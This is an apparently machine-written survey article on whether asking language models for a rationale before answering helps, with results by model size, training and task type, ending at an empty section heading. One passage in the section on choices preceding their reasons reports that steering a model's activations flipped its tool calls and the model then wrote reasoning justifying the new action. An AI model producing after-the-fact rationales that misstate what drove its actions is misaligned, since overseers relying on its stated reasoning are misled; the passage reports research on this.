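# Asking a language model to justify its choice before acting: when it helps, when it hurts, and what model capability has to do with it

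## What is compared when a model is asked for its reasons

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers use these models to make choices, such as which label fits a document, which answer to an exam question is right, or what an automated agent should do next. Whoever writes the prompt can ask for the choice alone or also for a rationale, meaning reasons for the choice in ordinary language. Asking for a rationale often changes the model's choice.

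Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether asking a model for its reasons first helps, and for which models. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) describe two conflicting reports. The earlier was that written reasoning helps large models and hurts small ones. The later was that it helps most for models that do not reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller. They disagree partly because "asking for reasons" can mean several kinds of request, and "large" can refer to several properties.

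### Three prompts for one decision

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested small open models on function calling. One prompt asked for a direct answer, telling the model to respond immediately with the call. Another was rationale-first: it told the model to think step by step within a fixed number of tokens, then added a line requesting the call based on that reasoning. In one case, the model had to answer a question about the weather using one of three functions. One took a city and a date, another took coordinates and returned a forecast, and the third took coordinates and a date. When given 32 tokens to reason in, a model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly chose a coordinates-based function. When given 256, it called photosynthesis.process, which was not on the list.

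A prompt can also have the model state its choice first and explain it afterwards, which is the answer-first order. Papers use different names for the same three arrangements.

| Order | What the model writes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | choice | label only, no chain-of-thought |
| Rationale-first | reasons, then choice | explain-then-predict, think-then-act |
| Answer-first | choice, then reasons | predict-then-explain, decide-then-explain |

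The order matters because each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own output. Write x for the prompt, r for the rationale and y for the choice. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, set out the two orders as two ways of factoring the same joint probability:

- Rationale-first: p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)
- Answer-first: p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

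Under rationale-first, the model conditions its choice y on the rationale r, so a different rationale can produce a different choice, whereas under answer-first it writes y before r. Lin and colleagues tested how strongly the action can depend on the rationale in a model that steers vehicles from camera images. When they inserted a wrong rationale before the action, keeping the image and the model fixed, the model's navigation F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

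The order of explanation and answer can affect a model's performance, even when nobody tampers with the explanation. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), Liang, Rippe and colleagues kept the instruction constant and changed only whether a short explanation came before or after the answer. On items where a picture contradicted a sentence, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% F1 when it explained first and 52.1% when it answered first, and its two answers agreed on only 58.1% of those items. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), however, GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it answered first, while the order made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5.

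Answer-first prompts, which ask the model to explain after it answers, can score differently from direct-answer prompts when they include worked examples. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved questions about short made-up passages. It scored 72.0% when the examples showed only answers, 81.1% when an explanation followed each answer, and 86.9% when the explanation came before the answer. The model's own explanation could not have affected the 81.1% score, because the model wrote it after answering. More than half of the improvement from 72.0% to 86.9% therefore came from the explanations in the prompt. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, left answer-first out of their scoring because the label comes first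 either way, which is fairly safe for prompts like theirs that have no worked examples.

### Choices that precede their reasons

A model may settle on a choice before it writes its rationale, so a rationale that can change the choice does not always do so. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning unprompted before they answer. The classifier predicted whether the model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning, scoring above 90% in all four pairings of model and benchmark. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, up to 79% of actions flipped, and the models often wrote reasoning that supported the new action. For example, one model normally declined a request to play a song when its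 only tool was a volume control. When its activations were pushed, it wrote reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, give a reason to be careful with such readings, which may pick up only the next word and not a decision. Just before a model named a wrong candidate in its rationale, their classifier recovered that candidate 97% of the time and the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The objection applies less to Esakkiraja and colleagues' result, because their reading came a whole rationale before the action and their intervention changed the action itself.

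But the opposite also happens on Han and colleagues' puzzles, which require several linked deductions. At the end of the prompt, their classifier could recover the answer of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only at chance, yet the model was right 99% of the time after writing a rationale. Llama-3.1-8B scored 18% on the same kind of puzzle when answering directly, which is chance, and 51% with a rationale. So only some choices need the written steps. That share probably shrinks as capability grows, at least for knowledge questions, since *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that the final answer became readable earlier in the reasoning as model size grew.

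### A sentence, a chain of steps, a built-in mode

Requests for a rationale differ in how much writing they ask for. The shortest is a one-sentence justification, which Liang and colleagues used. It ties a few words of evidence to the answer and leaves little room for intermediate work. Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or worked examples to get the model to reason step by step in writing before it answers. The difference between the two is large on an arithmetic problem, because the written steps hold partial results that later steps use. A question such as whether a review is favourable may not have any partial results to write down.

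For a reasoning mode, the developer trains the model to reason at length and provides a setting that turns this on or off. *HRBench* (2026) defines such a mode as a control parameter that sets how many tokens the model may use for reasoning before the final answer. A user can leave the mode off and still ask for a rationale, as Han and colleagues did, and the model then writes it as ordinary output text.

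Switching off a model's reasoning mode does not guarantee a direct answer, either. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with the mode off against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no such mode. On one standard set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 1,583 tokens per answer and the older model 703. On harder problems, the averages were 12,506 and 1,729. An experimenter who assumes that turning the mode off produces direct answers may be comparing two conditions that both involve long reasoning, one somewhat longer than the other.

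### Parameter count, capability and instruction-following

Claims about which models benefit usually compare them by parameter count, the number of adjustable values set during training. Parameter count is easy to look up for open models, but it is only a rough measure of capability, or how well a model does on relevant tasks. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), capability per parameter on reasoning benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months, while the number of facts a model of a given size can recall has not grown in the same way. A size threshold found in 2022 therefore cannot be applied unchanged to the models of 2026.

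Capability is hard to measure directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, passing 50% where the two are equal. The curve is flat at both ends, so a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard cannot separate models. Ho and colleagues also say that one number cannot capture everything. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one involving images.

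Instruction-following, or how reliably a model does what a prompt asks, is also a separate ability. Instruction tuning is further training meant to improve it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added demands that a program could check, such as using no commas. Qwen3-4B met all the demands on 44% of problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model did so on 41%. Two other models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each solved about 65% of the problems without the added demands, but met all the demands on 26% and 15% respectively. Asking a model for a rationale and then a choice in a fixed format tests both problem-solving and instruction-following.

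### The gain, and two claims about it

The gain from a rationale is the model's score with one minus its score when it answers directly, in percentage points. The result depends on how the evaluator gets the direct answer. A model asked to answer directly may still write out its reasoning, but the evaluator can prevent this by starting the answer for the model and cutting it short.

People often claim both that the gain rises with capability and that there is a capability threshold, a level below which the gain is zero or negative and above which it is positive. Shi and colleagues treat the two claims as one in their abstract, where a shift from hindering to helping counts as "indicating a positive correlation". Their results show why it is worth separating them. For untrained versions of one model family on Chinese language-understanding tasks, the average gain rose from −0.05 points at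 0.5 billion parameters to +1.2 at 7 billion and +1.84 at 32 billion, so it did change sign, though just barely. After training on the tasks with rationales, the same family's gain rose from −11.5 points at the smallest size to −3.7 at the largest, but never became positive.

Lin and colleagues found that reasoning before acting helped weaker driving and robot models but became neutral or harmful for stronger ones, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

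Researchers often use a model's direct-answer score as their measure of capability, but they also subtract that score when they calculate the gain from asking for reasons. A lucky run of direct answers therefore makes a model look more capable and its gain look smaller, so noise alone produces a downward slope of gain against capability. Ariel and colleagues avoided this by measuring capability and gain on different prompt templates.

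### An illustrative decomposition

A small formula helps to show how the sign could change. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no experiment established it:

accuracy with a rationale = v[qa + (1 − q)b]

Here v is the share of outputs that are usable, such as a call the program can read, and q is the share of rationales that are sound. Accuracy is a after a sound rationale and b after an unsound one.

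For example, a weak model with v = 0.90, q = 0.40, a = 0.90 and b = 0.20 would have an accuracy of 0.90 × (0.36 + 0.12), or 43%. If it scores 50% when answering directly, the rationale lowers its accuracy by 7 points. A strong model with v = 0.99, q = 0.85, a = 0.95 and b = 0.30 would reach 84%, a gain of 14 points if its direct score is 70%.

Instruction-following ability mainly affects v. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), three small models and GPT-4o solved 77% to 85% of school mathematics problems, but without guidance on format, none of them produced any answers in the structured form that the test required. Asking for a rationale first can lower v further. Liang and colleagues found more unreadable answers when the rationale came first than when the answer did. Forcing the format can raise v but reduce accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that it raised the share of valid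 outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the accuracy of the answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In the invented example, even perfect formatting would raise the weak model's score only to 48%, which is still below its direct score.

Reasoning skill affects q and a, and partly affects b. Unsound rationales usually reduce accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), final accuracy dropped by 40% on average when the first reasoning step was wrong. But b is not zero, because models often reach the right answer despite unsound reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

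Ye and Durrett's figures allow a rough version of this calculation with real data. They report how often the answer was right, how often every statement in the rationale matched the passage, and how often the two verdicts agreed. If we treat a rationale that matches the passage as sound, we can calculate the terms from these three rates. The accuracies already include any unusable outputs, so v drops out.

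| Model, made-up passages | q | a | b | Rationale-first | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| InstructGPT | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 58.4% | 54.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 86.0% | 72.0% |

The rationale-first column comes from a single set of worked examples and the direct column averages several, so small differences between them mean little. OPT's rationales were true to the passage more often than InstructGPT's, yet OPT scored about ten points lower when it gave a rationale first than when it answered directly. The true statements did not help because its answer followed from its own explanation only 47% of the time. For a rationale to help, it has to be relevant as well as true, and the model's answer has to follow from it.

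The higher the direct score, d, the harder it is for asking for reasons to improve on it, because the gain is positive only if q exceeds (d/v − b)/(a − b). To break even, the weak model would need 51% of its rationales to be sound, but only 40% are, while the strong model needs 63% and has 85%. If the strong model scored 90% directly on an easier task and its other terms stayed the same, it would need 94% of its rationales to be sound. If it scored 95% directly, it could not break even, because it would score only 94% with reasons even if every rationale were sound.

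## The 2022 experiments that found a size threshold, and how training moved it

The claim that reasons help only large models goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers put eight solved problems in front of each test question. They gave only the final answer after each problem when they wanted the model to answer directly, and wrote out the steps as well when they wanted it to give a rationale first. One problem asked how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The written solution noted that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

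They ran both prompts on models of 350 million to 540 billion parameters, including Google's LaMDA and PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. They had to assume the sizes of the GPT-3 models. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Rationale-first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
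| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method "only yields performance gains when used with models of ∼100B parameters", but in their own table PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion. In the appendix, they make the milder claim that written reasoning hurts most models under 10 billion. The only model they tested between 8 and 62 billion, the 20-billion-parameter UL2, gained 0.3 points. The method therefore went from hurting to helping somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and 100 billion is closer to the size at which the gains became large in all three families.

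The losses among small models were also tiny, because a model that scores below 5% cannot drop much further. On easier tests, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM improved, from 26.2% to 30.5% on a simpler set of word problems and from 55.1% to 75.2% on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Large models did not always gain. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost 6 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Wei and colleagues listed three conditions for a big gain: a large model, a task that needs several steps, and a score for direct answers that barely rises with model size.

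### Why the small models failed

Wei and colleagues described the small models' rationales as fluent but illogical. Many repeated themselves or trailed off without reaching an answer that a program could read. To see which errors a larger model fixes, they read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to a missing step, and the 540-billion-parameter version corrected a substantial share of both. In one problem, Tracy cuts a wire four feet long into six-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied four by six and answered 24. The larger one converted the wire's length to 48 inches and divided by six.

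They also read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found only one or two that had reached the right number through bad reasoning. Lucky answers are rare when a model has to produce a number instead of choosing from a few options. In the earlier decomposition, b is close to zero on this test, so a model's score is roughly the share of its rationales that are sound and end in a readable answer. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM needed about one such rationale in twenty to match its score from answering directly, but it produced fewer.

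### What the controls rule out

A written solution simultaneously adds more tokens, an equation, and relevant words in the prompt. Wei and colleagues used three controls to separate these, and they report detailed scores for the controls on the largest LaMDA model. That model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with a direct answer and 14.3% with full reasoning.

In one control, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It scored 6.4%, so extra tokens without content were not enough, although the row of dots was shorter than a full written solution.

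In another test, the model wrote only the equation and then the answer, and scored 5.4%. In one problem that illustrates why, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When the model wrote only an equation, it wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. On ASDiv, a set of simpler problems, writing only the equation raised the score from 40.1% to 45.9%, close to the 46.6% from full reasoning. Sentences seem to matter most when a problem is hard to turn into an equation.

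The last control, answer-first, used the same worked solutions in the prompt but placed each one after its answer. The model scored 6.1%, which counts against the idea that the solutions help merely by calling up relevant knowledge. This may not hold beyond arithmetic, since Ye and Durrett's answer-first examples raised one model's score by nine points on questions about short passages.

All three controls used models that already benefited from reasoning, so they help explain why large models gain from it but not why small models don't.

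### An instruction in place of examples

Small models might have failed because they learned little from the worked examples, rather than because they couldn't reason. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples and put the words "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then fed the model's response back to it with a closing phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that followed as the answer.

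With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this raised the score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. The largest PaLM improved by similar amounts. Across 17 models, from 0.3 to 540 billion parameters, small models did not benefit, which matched the pattern Wei and colleagues had found. Poor use of examples therefore cannot be the whole reason small models fail to benefit.

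The wording of the instruction had a large effect. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% accuracy, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. An irrelevant remark about a good restaurant gave 17.5%, about the same as no instruction. An experimenter who tried only a weak phrase would have measured a much smaller gain in the same model.

The closing phrase mattered even more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. With a phrase fitted to the answer format, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% when answering directly and 54.8% with reasoning, a gain of 42 points. With the phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% directly and 52.3% with reasoning, a loss of 2 points. The 12.7% score is far below chance, so most of those direct answers were probably unusable rather than wrong.

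On CommonsenseQA, the instruction lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model correctly chose a child's room as the likely place for a well-used toy car when it answered directly. With reasoning, it wrote that a child's room is usually in a house, and chose the house. On another question, it ended by naming three options, and the scoring rule counted only the first.

### Four models of about the same size

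The GPT-3 series in the table above does not isolate the effect of size, because training changed too. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that lost 1.6 points was text-curie-001, while the 175-billion-parameter model that gained 31.3 was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained later and differently. Kojima and colleagues note that the data for the "001" models ran to October 2019 and the data for text-davinci-002 to June 2021.

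Ye and Durrett's experiment nearly holds model size constant. OPT and GPT-3 each have 175 billion parameters, and outside researchers presumed the same of InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002. Ye and Durrett tested the models on the made-up passages and two other tasks. Adversarial HotpotQA asks questions that link two paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs mixed in. E-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows the gain from putting the rationale first.

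| Model | Made-up passages | Adversarial HotpotQA | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.9 | +2.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 | +5.0 | −2.9 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 | +4.7 | +6.5 |

Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three tasks. Each task had 250 questions, and changing the worked examples moved some scores by more than five points, so the smaller differences mean little. The two largest differences are well beyond that noise. InstructGPT lost 15 points on E-SNLI, and text-davinci-002 gained almost 15 on the made-up passages.

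A model can therefore have well over 100 billion parameters and still do worse when it gives reasons. Instruction tuning alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since InstructGPT had also been instruction-tuned. Ye and Durrett declined to name a cause because OpenAI had not disclosed how text-davinci-002 differed from its predecessor. But within both the PaLM and LaMDA families, the gains from giving reasons on GSM8K still grew with model size. Training evidently changed how much a model of a given size gained, but size still mattered.

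### Teaching small models to write rationales

If training can produce the gain in a large model, it might do so in a small one. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had text-davinci-002 write step-by-step solutions to the training questions from 12 tasks. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer and trained GPT-3 models of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to reproduce them.

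Before this training, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 3.3% on MultiArith when answering directly and 5.0% when told to think step by step. Afterwards it scored 33.3%. The two smaller models reached 13.3% and 6.1%, so size still mattered on this task. Size mattered much less for tracking whether a coin is heads up after several flips. Even the 0.3-billion-parameter model scored 99.3% on that task, above its teacher model's 92.7%.

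Part of such an improvement comes from practice on the task, not from the rationales. To separate the two, Ho, Schmid and Yun also trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model on the answers alone. The model trained on rationales did better than this version on seven of the 12 tasks and worse on five. It scored 46 points higher on working out dates and 18 higher on MultiArith, but 19 lower on CommonsenseQA and 10 lower on StrategyQA.

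The comparison was somewhat unfair to rationales, because throwing out solutions with wrong answers left fewer questions to train on. When text-davinci-002 wrote up to 64 different solutions per question, the student's score on SVAMP, another set of word problems, rose from 12.7% to 30.3%, compared with 20.7% from training on answers alone. On StrategyQA, the student trained on the extra solutions scored 7 points lower than with answers alone. So training made rationales useful on many tasks for models well below 10 billion parameters, where prompting had failed. Most of those tasks had intermediate results to write down.

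### The 1.6-billion figure

By 2025 the proposed threshold had dropped to less than a fiftieth of the original. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) gave 23 open models of under 10 billion parameters the CommonsenseQA worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written. Accuracy jumped from 19.6% for the largest GPT-2 (1.54 billion parameters) to 43.0% for Stable LM 2 (1.6 billion). They called this a critical threshold for reasoning.

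Stable LM 2, the model just above the jump, has about 100 million (7%) more parameters than GPT-2, the model just below it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. Stable LM 2 came out in 2024 and was trained on a far broader collection that included code and mathematics. The difference in training is a more likely cause of the jump than the extra parameters. Hsiao and Dutta also report that the OpenELM family did not show the jump, even though its largest models have 3 billion parameters.

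Their tests of formal deduction gave several different size thresholds. All the models scored above 95% on simple rules, such as inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B". For proof by cases, Hsiao and Dutta placed the threshold between 0.77 and 1.1 billion parameters, because a GPT-2 model of the smaller size scored 0% and an OpenELM model of the larger size scored 53%. But an OpenELM model with 270 million parameters scored 41% on the same rule before any extra training. That result fits a difference between model families better than a minimum size.

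Comparing the 1.6 billion and 100 billion thresholds has a more basic problem. Hsiao and Dutta always asked for reasoning and never for a direct answer, so they measured accuracy with a rationale, not how much the rationale improved it. Their models above 1.6 billion parameters may be better at CommonsenseQA whether or not they are asked to reason, and larger models had lost accuracy on this test when they reasoned.

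### Reasoning modes below two billion parameters

Alibaba's Qwen3 models give a more useful comparison because users can turn reasoning on or off in the same model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained the smaller models on answers that larger Qwen3 models had generated in both modes. The smaller models then generated their own answers, and Alibaba trained them to bring their probabilities for each token closer to a larger model's. The report gives scores for both modes on MATH-500, a broad set of competition problems, and on the much harder AIME 2024.

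| Parameters | MATH-500, off | MATH-500, on | Gain | AIME 2024, off | AIME 2024, on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.2% | 77.6% | +22.4 | 3.4% | 10.7% | +7.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 73.0% | 93.4% | +20.4 | 13.4% | 48.3% | +34.9 |
| 4 billion | 84.8% | 97.0% | +12.2 | 25.0% | 73.8% | +48.8 |
| 8 billion | 87.4% | 97.4% | +10.0 | 29.1% | 76.0% | +46.9 |
| 32 billion | 88.6% | 97.2% | +8.6 | 31.0% | 81.4% | +50.4 |
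| 235 billion | 91.2% | 98.0% | +6.8 | 40.1% | 85.7% | +45.6 |

No size threshold appears here, because even the smallest model gains on both tests. On MATH-500, the easier test, the gain shrinks as the models grow, since the larger ones already score close to 90% with the mode off. On AIME 2024, the harder test, the gain rises steeply up to 4 billion parameters and then levels off. Whether small or large models seem to benefit more therefore depends on the difficulty of the test.

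The gain from written reasoning over a bare answer could be larger than these results show, because the models were not limited to a bare answer with the reasoning mode off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning the mode off inserts an empty reasoning section, after which the model has learned to respond immediately. But the Qwen team allowed at least 32,768 tokens for that response, and the 4-billion-parameter model can write thousands of tokens with the mode off, as noted earlier.

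The mode did not help on every test. On RULER, which tests how well models handle long inputs, all six models that the Qwen team tested scored lower with the mode on. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 89.1% to 84.4%, and the largest fell from 95.0% to 92.2%.

### When training on long reasoning lowers the score

Training a small model on long solutions is not enough to reproduce these results. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They varied the number of solutions from 8,000 to 220,000 and averaged each model's accuracy over three mathematics tests.

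After 8,000 solutions, accuracy had dropped across all the model families. Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell to about a quarter of its original score, and even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 slipped from 50% to 45%. The 14-billion-parameter model passed its original score after 16,000 solutions, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version needed 32,000. The smallest models never regained their original scores. After all 220,000 solutions, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma scored 15%, down from 24%.

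Luo and colleagues attribute this to the models learning the style of long reasoning before the skill. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of responses in which Qwen2.5 models stopped to reconsider rose from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest, and the extra steps gave the models more chances to make mistakes. To test this without requiring the models to understand word problems, Luo and colleagues gave them plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 30% in accuracy while its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. In the decomposition's terms, longer rationales lowered q, the share of rationales that are sound.

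These losses compare models before and after training, and neither score is for a direct answer, since the original models could already write out short solutions. Long reasoning can therefore be worse than short reasoning for a small model, but both could still be better than no reasoning.

It also does not contradict the gains of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. That model started from a stronger base, and its training included correction on its own answers as well as imitation of another model's. The correction probably matters a good deal. When the Qwen team applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model previously trained only by imitation, the AIME 2024 score rose from 55.0% to 74.4%.

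### What a parameter count can locate

A parameter count can bracket the threshold at which reasoning starts to help, but only within one family of models and for the same kind of training, prompt and task. For PaLM on GSM8K, with the eight worked examples of 2022, reasoning went from lowering accuracy to raising it somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters. That range does not apply to other models. Before any instruction tuning, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 59.6% on GSM8K, slightly more than the 56.9% that PaLM reached with reasoning and 900 times as many parameters. The prompts may have differed, but no plausible difference in prompts would restore 100 billion parameters as the minimum for reasoning to help.

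It is also not always clear which parameter count to use, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters but activates 3 billion at a time. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 80.4% on AIME 2024, close to the 32-billion-parameter model and well above the 4-billion one. By its active parameters, it would count as a small model, even though its gain was similar to a large model's.

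The threshold can also rise again on new tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5, a later generation, on questions about three-dimensional scenes, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 58.6 to 54.0 and raised the 27-billion-parameter model's from 53.4 to 67.0. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 49.0 to 51.0, but its score without reasoning was the same in every run and identical to the 2-billion-parameter model's, which suggests that both were giving the same answer to every question. As in 2022, reasoning hurt a small model and helped a large one, even though earlier models in the same family had gained from it on mathematics at 0.6 billion parameters.

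The style of reasoning requested in the prompt also matters. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five styles of written reasoning on 15 models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. Styles that require the model to explore several paths and backtrack helped on open-ended puzzles but failed on the smaller models, which tended to guess early and ignore instructions about how to reason. A model that benefits from writing a plain list of steps can therefore still be too small to benefit from a more elaborate style on the same problem.

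## Mathematics against other tasks: is it the task and not the model?

The experiments behind the size thresholds mostly used arithmetic. On questions of everyday knowledge, even the largest models of 2022 sometimes scored lower when they reasoned first. Perhaps whether reasoning first helps depends on the kind of task, and model size only seemed to matter because small models are bad at arithmetic. If so, reasoning first on a given task would either help every model or hurt every model. A weaker version is that the task limits the possible gain, and the model's capability determines how much of it the model achieves.

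### Gains by kind of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers on the same model and dataset, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a short program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

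Published comparisons use different set-ups, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They checked that the direct answers came almost immediately. They use "soft reasoning" to mean questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as short murder mysteries.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Rationale-first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
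| Symbolic and logical | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

The mathematics figure is probably too low, because it includes a set of graduate-level science questions on which every model scored close to chance with either prompt. In the bottom three rows, 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset showed a statistically significant gain, so the gains there were not all noise. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts. But most of the pairings showed no reliable effect, and Shi and colleagues similarly found gains of under two points on Chinese language-understanding tasks.

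### The equals sign

Nearly half of those 59 gains came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Only about a tenth of MMLU questions had one in either place, yet they accounted for more than half of the total gain in 11 of the 14 models.

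The share of the gain that came from questions with an equals sign varied widely between models. It was 94% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but that model gained only 1.9 points overall. For Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, the share was under 10%. Only 0.6 of its 6-point gain came from these questions, presumably because it couldn't do the mathematics even when it wrote out the steps. The paper's summary figure, "as much as 95%", is close to the top of the range rather than an average.

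A question also counts as mathematical if the model writes an equation in its response, so the split depends partly on the model. This probably made little difference on MMLU, where the share of questions with an equals sign was between 8% and 11% for every model.

### Why written steps help with calculation

All of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer can build on the results of earlier layers, so a single pass allows only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. In ((7 × 8 − 6) ÷ 5) + 4, the subtraction needs the result 56, the division needs 50 and the addition needs 10. A model that answers directly has to fit this whole chain into very few passes, but if it first writes "56", it can read that result back on the next pass and use the full stack of layers for the subtraction.

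Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, takes this account from a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu. They proved that a transformer with a given number of layers fails at certain chains of dependent lookups when the prompt is long enough, and that written steps make such chains far easier. For the models Kurtulush tested, "long enough" means more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The theorem therefore shows that a limit exists, but it can't be used to find that limit on a real exam question.

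Sprague and colleagues had models write a short Python program as a plan for solving a word problem, then varied how the model got from the plan to the answer. On a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 4.4% when it answered directly and 5.5% when it wrote a plan and then answered immediately. Working through the plan step by step raised the score to 32.4%, and running the program raised it to 57.9%. The model's plans were often correct, and most of the benefit came from carrying out the calculation. On the original GSM8K, where the numbers are smaller, ordinary written reasoning scored 86.4%, compared with 80.3% for running the program.

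### A test on five benchmarks

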